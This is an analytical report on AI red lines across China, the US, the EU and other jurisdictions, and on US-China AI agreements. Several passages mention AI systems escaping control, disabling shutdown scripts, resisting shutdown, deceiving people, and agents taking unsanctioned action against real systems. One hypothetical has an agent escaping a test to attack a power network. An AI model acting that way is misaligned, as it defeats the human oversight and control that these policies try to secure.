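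Officials are also still building the testing system needed to make the framework work. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China's national radio (央广网), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a plan to combine companies' self-assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, acknowledged that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails.

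China has binding AI prohibitions, but they differ from the red lines the scientists proposed. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, services may not produce content that incites people to subvert state power, damages national unity or promotes terrorism. Companies that break these rules face penalties. But the measures apply only to services offered to the public in China. They would not cover a self-improving model that a company trained and used only in its own research, which is the kind of system the scientists wanted to forbid.

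### Red lines and bottom lines

Chinese officials use two terms for limits. A red line (红线) is a boundary that nobody may cross, and a bottom line (底线) is a minimum that people must maintain. Chinese leaders also talk about "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), which means preparing for the worst case.

Chinese officials seem to prefer the term "bottom line" to "red line" when discussing AI. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council that countries must keep to the bottom line of peaceful use, security and controllability (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). A year later, a ministry spokesperson promised to hold to "the bottom line of security" (Zhang, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, 2026). The term suits a government that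 wants to keep its options open, because it sets a condition, that AI be secure and controllable, without identifying an action or ability that would violate it.

English readers can miss the term. In the Foreign Ministry's English version of Sun Xiaobo's August speech, he asks countries to "consolidate the security bulwark". In the version that Fudan University published, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), the wording is "strengthen the safety baseline". Both are presumably translations of the stock phrase 筑牢安全底线, which roughly means "build a solid bottom line for security".

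Red lines in Chinese policy can be precise. The best known requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu (about 120 million hectares) of farmland. Officials have published nothing comparable for AI, such as a level of hacking skill above which a model may not be released. The red lines in version 3.0 mentioned on *News 1+1* were forbidden practices in downloading and using open-source models.

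"Red line" and "safety bottom line" also cover political matters. At his meeting with President Biden in November 2024, Xi listed four red lines for relations with the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 applies the safety bottom line to threats to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival. In Chinese doctrine, national security includes political security, above all the security of the Party's rule. TC260 also warns about training data and attacks that cause models to output illegal information, which includes subversive content under the Interim Measures.

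The same bottom line can therefore cover an engineered pandemic and a chatbot that criticises the Party. An agreement with Western governments would have to separate the two, for instance by naming biological weapons and self-replication and omitting the word "security". That looks feasible because TC260 already lists these dangers separately.

Some Chinese scholars use "bottom line" in a sense closer to the scientists' red lines. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains officials, wrote a 2025 paper on designing a safety bottom line for AI. Weng takes the Chernobyl disaster as a model for what AI could do and proposes safety thresholds, fault-tolerant backup systems and worst-case planning. The paper is academic work, not policy, but it shows how a Chinese official could argue for a hard technical limit in the Party's own language.

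### What Beijing wants besides safety

The IDAIS scientists wrote little about who gets to use AI, but the subject takes up more space in Chinese speeches than catastrophic risk does. Sun's themes in August included innovation, safety, exchange between civilisations and global governance, and only the part on safety dealt with control.

At the UN in September 2025, Ma put sovereign equality first among China's five principles for governing AI and said that every country has a right to develop the technology. A ban on the most capable systems could look like a violation of that right if countries that already had such systems kept them. Nuclear non-proliferation has had the same problem for decades.

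China and Zambia lead a UN group on AI capacity-building, which promotes AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries. According to *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026), the group held four open meetings and three workshops in China in its first two years, with nearly 200 representatives attending the workshops. The programme is modest, but it provides something developing countries have asked for, and few of them have asked for limits on frontier AI.

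Beijing wants the UN to lead on AI governance because every country has a seat there. In practice, this favours broad declarations, since almost 200 governments have to accept the wording. It also makes a quick agreement between the few countries that build frontier AI less likely. China has not ruled out such an agreement, and it also talks to Washington directly.

Chinese officials object to American export controls and to AI coalitions that leave China out. TC260 treats the controls as a safety problem, and version 3.0's list of risks to AI supply chains includes "individual countries" using them to cut off chips, software and services. The scientists' 2024 enforcement plan would deny countries with weak safety rules access to global markets. Beijing would probably object to this as another form of exclusion, unless it had a large part in setting the standard.

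In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Ma said its purpose was to spread the benefits of AI and close the gap between rich and poor countries, and hoped it would work alongside the UN's dialogue on AI. In version 3.0, TC260 also gives WAICO a role in safety, calling it an authoritative and open platform for cooperation. WAICO could therefore eventually produce safety standards, but Chinese officials have not presented it as a place to negotiate prohibitions. Its 29 signatories are also a small minority of the UN's 193 members.

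### Signs of change in November 2026

On 3 November, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on a basic and comprehensive AI law. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, noted that the country still had no national law specifically on AI. The agency also promised safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The Interim Measures already set rules for training data, but only for services offered to the public. Life-cycle standards would apply more broadly if they also covered models that companies use only internally.

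On 31 July, the agency's spokesperson had already promised a law, according to TMTPost, a Chinese technology site. The State Council, China's cabinet, had included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. The November statement suggests that the law is back on the agenda, but it is weaker evidence that the law will arrive soon. The agency has not said whether the law would restrict dangerous capabilities.

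At the same press conference, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director at the agency, said that AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. According to Sina's report, Wang wanted countries to develop safety standards jointly and warn each other about vulnerabilities. Wang also said that a Chinese model had helped deal with an international emergency, presumably the attack on Hugging Face. Guangming Daily had reported in August that Hugging Face used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 model to block the intruder. Beijing can conclude from the incident that AI agents can get out of control and that Chinese open models are part of the defence.

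#### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published an essay with stronger language. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance", 2026), signed Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival.

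The author also wanted governments to draw safety red lines that nobody may cross (划定不可逾越的安全红线), but did not say what they should be. In the same passage, the author argued against black-and-white thinking and against imposing a single model of regulation, and supported each country's right to choose its own. These positions are hard to combine, because a red line that applies everywhere is a uniform rule. Perhaps the author wanted a few common limits and national freedom on everything else, which is also what the Global Call's organisers want.

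Elsewhere the author doubts that agreement is near, arguing that countries differ over where to draw ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. This is partly because Western countries start from individual rights, while developing countries balance these against the public interest. The author recommends building trust through practical cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, before turning to harder ones. Campaigners, by contrast, see red lines on catastrophic risk as the easiest thing for rivals to agree on.

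*Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, and officials read it to learn which ideas the leadership favours. Its editors would be very unlikely to print a warning about human extinction that senior figures found unacceptable. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026). On 27 November, the journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article and the sentence on red lines in a companion piece.

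The essay creates no duties for regulators or companies. "Qing Yuan" is probably a pen name, so readers cannot tell which office, if any, the author represents. The author quotes Xi on the need to keep AI safe and controllable, but the sentence about human survival is the author's own. TC260 had already warned in a 2024 technical document that AI might try to take control from humans. Now that the warning has appeared in the Party's main journal, it is safer for other officials to repeat.

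### Concern or diplomacy?

One reading of these texts is that Chinese officials really are worried about catastrophic risk. The technical detail supports this reading, because a government that only wanted to look responsible abroad would have little need to explain to its own companies how a model might disable a shutdown script. The warnings also became more specific as evidence accumulated, and they began before the incidents of 2026 made such warnings common. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers were describing. The Party also has its own reason to fear a technology that nobody controls, because it tries to keep control of every other source of power in the country.

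The more sceptical reading is that the texts serve China's diplomacy without requiring it to give anything up. Warnings about risk allow Beijing to appear as the responsible power while Washington rejects global rules. They also support its complaints about export controls and its case for WAICO. TC260 published version 3.0 in Chinese and English, so foreigners were part of the intended audience. A July article on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), or "Who takes the blame for AI possibly losing control?", combines concern about risk with diplomacy. Its author, Zhong Yan, treated loss of control as a real risk and asked leading companies to install guardrails. Zhong Yan then blamed America's market-led policy for the attack on Hugging Face and criticised the European Union for regulating too much.

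Beijing's reaction to proposals for a slowdown also supports the sceptics. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing dismissed some Western warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. A government can believe a danger is real and still suspect its rivals' motives for raising it, but that suspicion makes it harder to agree on limits.

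Open-source models are a better test of the government's commitment to red lines than speeches are, because safety concerns about them conflict with the national interest. TC260 writes that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot fix every copy afterwards. If officials took a capability red line seriously, they would eventually have to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that was too dangerous. Yet China's diplomats promote open-source AI at the UN as a benefit to poorer countries, and it helps Chinese companies win users abroad. There is no public record of Beijing blocking a release because of catastrophic risk.

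The texts are fairly good evidence that China's government is concerned, but weak evidence that it would accept binding limits. The planned AI law could provide stronger evidence if it required developers to prove, before releasing a model, that the model lacked certain abilities. If the law instead covered content, data and labelling, the sceptics would have the better case.

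## Which red lines have Western governments accepted?

Western governments disagree about AI red lines. The European Union bans certain AI uses by law. The United States prefers voluntary arrangements with its companies and rejects any international body with authority over AI. Neither has a law forbidding the capabilities on the scientists' 2024 Beijing list.

The United States, the United Kingdom and France share a red line on how AI may be used with nuclear weapons. In 2022 they told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use these weapons.

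### How the American position changed

In May 2024 the United States signed the Seoul ministerial statement, agreeing to work with other countries on thresholds for severe AI risks. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

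The representative argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangers progress. The second objection goes further, because a government that doubts these risks has little reason to accept even a limit it enforces itself.

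The administration took a similar view at home. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government was so concerned about overregulation that it opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI.

According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), US officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and engaged with the issue mainly by trying to override state safety laws. They became more worried in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills. An executive order followed in June and dealt mostly with cybersecurity.

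### Early access without a licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

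A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. If it does, the developer can give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early.

A developer can decline to take part, and the order gives agencies no power to stop a release if they dislike what they find. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Trump justified this by saying that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

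The American threshold therefore triggers an offer of cooperation, not the prohibition that a red line would. It would also be hard to turn into an international limit. It covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or loss of control, and because the process is classified, Chinese officials could not compare the threshold with one of their own.

The order also does not make clear who would test the models. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it does not explicitly tell agencies to evaluate models during the 30 days, beyond identifying which ones are covered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that already had testing agreements with five leading developers, may or may not be involved.

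In practice the government may be stricter than the order suggests. One bill in Congress would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In July, Kerry published an article about what he called the administration's "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models. If officials can hold back a model through informal pressure, the United States has something like a veto over dangerous systems. But without a published standard, neither developers nor other governments can know in advance which models it will block.

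On 5 June Trump also signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. Tanner and colleagues report that it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A company could therefore lose federal business if it held the government to its own red line on use, such as a ban on surveillance. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

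### Trump's statements in autumn 2026

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

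The November remarks are consistent with each other if Trump accepts voluntary precautions by companies but rejects rules that a regulator could enforce. The "hoax" remark is harder to fit with what his administration did next. By the end of September, Trump and six companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

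Trump's condition about China matters most for an international agreement, because a limit that China also kept and Washington could verify would meet that condition. But Trump has not proposed a mutual limit on AI capabilities, and such a limit would seem to fall under "any form" of robust regulation.

The accord is the closest thing to a federal safety standard for frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

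However, ifeng reported that the accord's signatories had not yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. Until they do, an auditor could confirm that a company has controls, but not that its models have stayed within any particular limit.

Congress could impose firmer rules. Three proposals, none of which is law, would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let CAISI limit how quickly companies' models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research, which would come close to the scientists' red line on self-improvement. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was little consensus among legislators and that Trump still opposed regulation.

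### What the European Union bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a list of AI practices, and most of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the practices are banned because they "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". The table below draws on the text published by the Future of Life Institute and on the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

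| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same harm test applies |
| Social scoring | The score must lead to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
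| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases from the internet or CCTV | The ban covers untargeted scraping |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are allowed |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data is allowed |
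| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police may use it for three kinds of serious case, with prior authorisation |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent | The ban on suppliers depends on the system's purpose or a lack of safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same test applies to suppliers, and lawful police work and safety testing are exempt |

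These red lines mostly restrict how AI is used, and few are absolute. For example, police may use live facial recognition to find a missing person, prevent an imminent attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In urgent cases police may start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours and delete the data if approval is refused. The AI Act also exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its prohibitions do not cover the weapons and nuclear command systems on the Global Call's list.

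The last two bans in the table are new. National governments, acting through the Council, added a ban in March 2026 that the European Commission had not proposed, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both bans became law in July and have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The same package postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, so European legislators were willing to add prohibitions even while relaxing other rules.

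The new bans fall between a prohibition and a threshold. A supplier breaks them by selling a system intended to make the forbidden material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces the material without significant technical modification. According to the EU text, the prohibition should not stop anyone from developing the technical ability to generate such material.

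European authorities, and ultimately courts, decide whether the safeguards are adequate, unlike under the Seoul pledge. Legislators could write a similar rule for biology but so far have not. It would ban the sale of any model that foreseeably helps users build a biological weapon and lacks adequate safeguards.

### How the EU treats the most capable models

The AI Act addresses the dangers of frontier AI by imposing duties on its developers. A general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

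The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer that fails in its duties. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike the voluntary US framework, the AI Act gives a public authority legal power over the most capable models. But it sets no level of hacking skill or biological knowledge above which a model is unlawful, so it allows a very dangerous ability if the developer can show that it has dealt with the risk.

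The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as systemic risks. For loss of control, it includes an obligation not to proceed in some circumstances. However, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the code binds only companies that sign it. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed it.

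The European system resembles the safety assurance framework from Venice more than it resembles the scientists' other proposals. But the AI Act does not require independent auditors for its mandatory evaluations, and without common red lines, European developers have more freedom to choose the level of risk at which they would stop.

### Britain and France

Britain relies mainly on testing. Its AI Security Institute evaluates only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute can find evidence that a model has crossed a red line, but it cannot force the developer to change the model.

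David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that "resilience" was the only way forward in a world flooded with powerful AI. He was arguing for preparing society to withstand dangerous systems, which does not commit Britain to banning them. Britain has since also come to favour a single set of global standards, as the foreign secretary's speech to the Council in September 2026 showed.

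France is bound by the AI Act and wants a global mechanism for governing AI, but it also courts the industry. It invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Mistral and other companies to the G7 summit it hosted at Évian in June 2026. The G7 leaders promised coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On other AI subjects, according to Tanner and colleagues, they focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. France did not use the summit to secure a red line on frontier capabilities.

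### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* can be used to check how typical the European pattern is. For the paper, five researchers examined 19 countries and the EU in June and July 2026. They chose places that do not host a frontier developer but influence how people use AI, including Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.

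The researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills in full, and recorded each relevant provision separately. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The study covers 101 documents and excludes military and national security rules because governments often keep them secret.

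Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 concern how people use AI, 24 concern what a system can do, and 13 concern a harmful result. Only about a fifth of the capability prohibitions are legally binding. None of the 127 specifies a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56% do not mention how to detect a breach.

Coverage is weakest for the most serious dangers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* records one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. It records more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates, largely in ethical guidance. Countries tend to prohibit what their existing criminal or online safety laws already address, and few had laws on self-replicating machines.

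The study counts only rules that address AI specifically, so it leaves out general bans on biological weapons, which apply whatever tools the offender uses. The figures therefore do not mean that using AI to build a biological weapon is legal in 19 countries. Those countries lack a rule that applies earlier, to the developer of a model that could help someone build such a weapon. The sample is not representative of the world, and the study covers what the texts require, which may differ from what authorities do.

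The Australian state of New South Wales has one of the closest matches to the Beijing list. It requires its agencies to assess their AI systems under a framework that includes limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. Agencies must also assess whether a system resists being shut down, deceives people or tries to preserve itself. A Western government has thus turned these concerns into administrative rules, but the rules bind only the state's own agencies and would not stop a company from developing such a system.

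The researchers conclude that national laws offer negotiators little to build on for the most severe risks. That makes it harder for the Global Call's organisers to build on countries' existing rules, as they hope to do. It also means that Western governments have almost no capability red lines of their own that they could ask Beijing to adopt.

### Social scoring and biometric surveillance

The West has much more law on surveillance, where European rules conflict with Chinese practice. The best-known part of China's social credit system is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey judgments, usually by not paying a debt. People on the list can lose the right to buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities, such as Rongcheng in Shandong, have also given residents points for good behaviour and deducted them for bad. China does not have a single AI system that scores every citizen,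 although Western commentary sometimes suggests it does.

The EU's ban would cover only some of this. It would probably prohibit a city from using AI to score residents' social behaviour and then denying them an unrelated service because of the score. The court blacklist would probably still be allowed. Although a travel ban has little to do with an unpaid debt, the penalty follows from a court record and does not require an AI system to evaluate the person.

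The conflict over biometric surveillance is more direct. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows identification equipment in public places if it is necessary for public security and signs inform people about it. The law does not require a judge to approve each search. Rules in force since June 2025 restrict facial recognition by businesses and ban it in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. These limits still leave the police with broad powers that the EU tries to confine to exceptional cases.

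Xinjiang is the extreme example. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that a police platform there combined data about residents and flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as avoiding their neighbours or using an unusual amount of electricity. The EU bans predictions of crime based solely on this kind of profiling. A joint ban would require Beijing to give up a tool it considers part of public security, while EU governments would give up almost nothing they can still legally do.

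Western governments are also divided among themselves. British police use live facial recognition, and the US has no general federal ban on it, so Britain and the US might also resist an international version of the EU's rule.

Other red lines on how AI is used could also unite the EU, the US and China. The EU now bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones. China's rules for generative AI prohibit all pornographic content. Their reasons differ, but all three governments would treat an app that makes sexual images of children as unacceptable.

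Campaigners could try to avoid the dispute by leaving out surveillance, as the Global Call's organisers did in their six areas of agreement, but this would exclude eight of the EU's prohibitions on surveillance. Those eight are the largest set of binding AI prohibitions that the researchers found in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

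## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed in writing on one AI red line, which is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on it in November 2024. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi added a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither forbids anything. After the two leaders met again that November, the American Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though neither government appears to have published that agreement. The two countries have not agreed on any limit to AI systems' capabilities.

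### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. They issued no joint statement, but each government published its own account and called the meeting constructive. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, which American officials had said beforehand were not up for negotiation. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

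When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). China's account included the same point. Neither president signed anything, so the agreement consists of matching sentences in the two accounts and has no legal force. The two leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which is too general to rule anything out.

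China was accepting a position that the United States, Britain and France had held since 2022. In May 2024 an American arms control official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to adopt it too.

This is the clearest red line the two governments share because it specifies one decision and who must make it. A computer that could order a nuclear strike by itself would plainly breach the statement, whereas Xi's broader wording about human control doesn't specify any action that would breach it.

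Both sides also gave up very little by making the statement. The main reason to cross the line would be to guarantee retaliation if an enemy's first strike killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system for this in the 1980s, called Perimeter, but by most accounts it left the last step to human officers. Few leaders would want to automate more than that, and each country would be in danger if the other did. The statement also doesn't restrict AI companies. A red line on self-improving AI would be much harder to accept, because it would stop companies from doing something they want to do.

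### What the nuclear statement leaves out

Biden and Xi did not agree on any way to check that each side was keeping its word. Checking would probably mean examining some of the most secret software either country has. The two countries also had no regular forum for discussing it, because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

The statement does not cover early-warning systems, which detect incoming attacks. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert. If an AI system made a similar mistake today and a president believed it, a human would still make the decision to retaliate, so both countries could say they had kept the agreement.

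Decision support raises a similar problem. An AI system might sort the intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to approve or reject it. The leader would formally be in control but might have no independent way to judge the advice. The Western promise of 2022 is broader because it also covers the actions that inform the decision.

The statement also does not cover an AI cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems, although such an attack could make a government believe a nuclear strike was coming. These omissions matter more as armed forces adopt AI. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of agreement, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security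 experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Tsinghua CISS records that the leaders agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The summit appears to have produced no specific limit. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals of any kind. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, writing that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

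Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" for their relationship. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) puts it at the top of a list of benefits for American workers, farmers and industry. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by stability. They could also mean different things by "human control".

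Plans for the dialogue became public in July. According to Asia Times (2026), the agenda for Xi's return visit included the risks of frontier AI and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese state media and commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They also expected the United States to tighten its controls on Chinese AI regardless.

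The incident channel began as an American proposal. Days before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

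On 24 September, the day Xi came to the White House, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported him saying that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi's remarks that day do not fit Trump's account of China's position well. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted them. In the Chinese account that Lonergan quotes, the two countries "can" continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and AI "must be kept under human control".

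Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet on what the leaders had settled, and China published its own list the next day. The AI passages from the two documents, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Each government announced both a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

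The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese list, reproduced in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The choice may be a matter of taste, but it could also affect what a future agreement covers. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a limit on it might not cover any model that exists today.

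The Chinese list also leaves out the 2024 nuclear statement and Xi's point about keeping AI under human control. Beijing attributed that point to Xi and did not claim that Trump had agreed to it.

### How an incident channel differs from a red line

A red line forbids something in advance, while an incident channel lets one government tell the other about something that has already happened. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Under a red line on such systems, the company should never have built or released the agent, and Beijing could accuse the United States of breaking an agreement. If the governments had only an incident channel, Washington could call to explain that the attack was an accident. Nobody would have broken a rule between the two governments, and the company could keep developing the agent.

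The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on both kinds of measure in the summer of 1963. In June they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which helped them manage crises but did not ban anything. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan does not consider them arms control because they do not restrain innovation in either country, change the balance of AI power between the two, or include enforcement or verification.

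A channel between the two governments can be useful even without a red line, especially when an AI system acts against its owner's wishes. The country it harms may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. Sharing incident reports could also help with a later agreement, because the governments would learn which dangers they both face.

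Berkowitz reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the September channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Soviet Union and the United States were more precise in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In the published AI passages, Washington and Beijing promise to establish a channel but do not promise to use it in any particular case.

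Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military hotline during the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes such silences to China's rigid hierarchy, in which officials will not speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response. AsiaOne quotes Freeman as saying this "may take days if not longer". That may be too slow for a cyberattack by an AI system, which could do its damage in minutes.

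The channel also depends on AI companies reporting incidents quickly to their own governments, because a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of. In October the White House task force on AI told American developers to do this, which could make the channel more useful.

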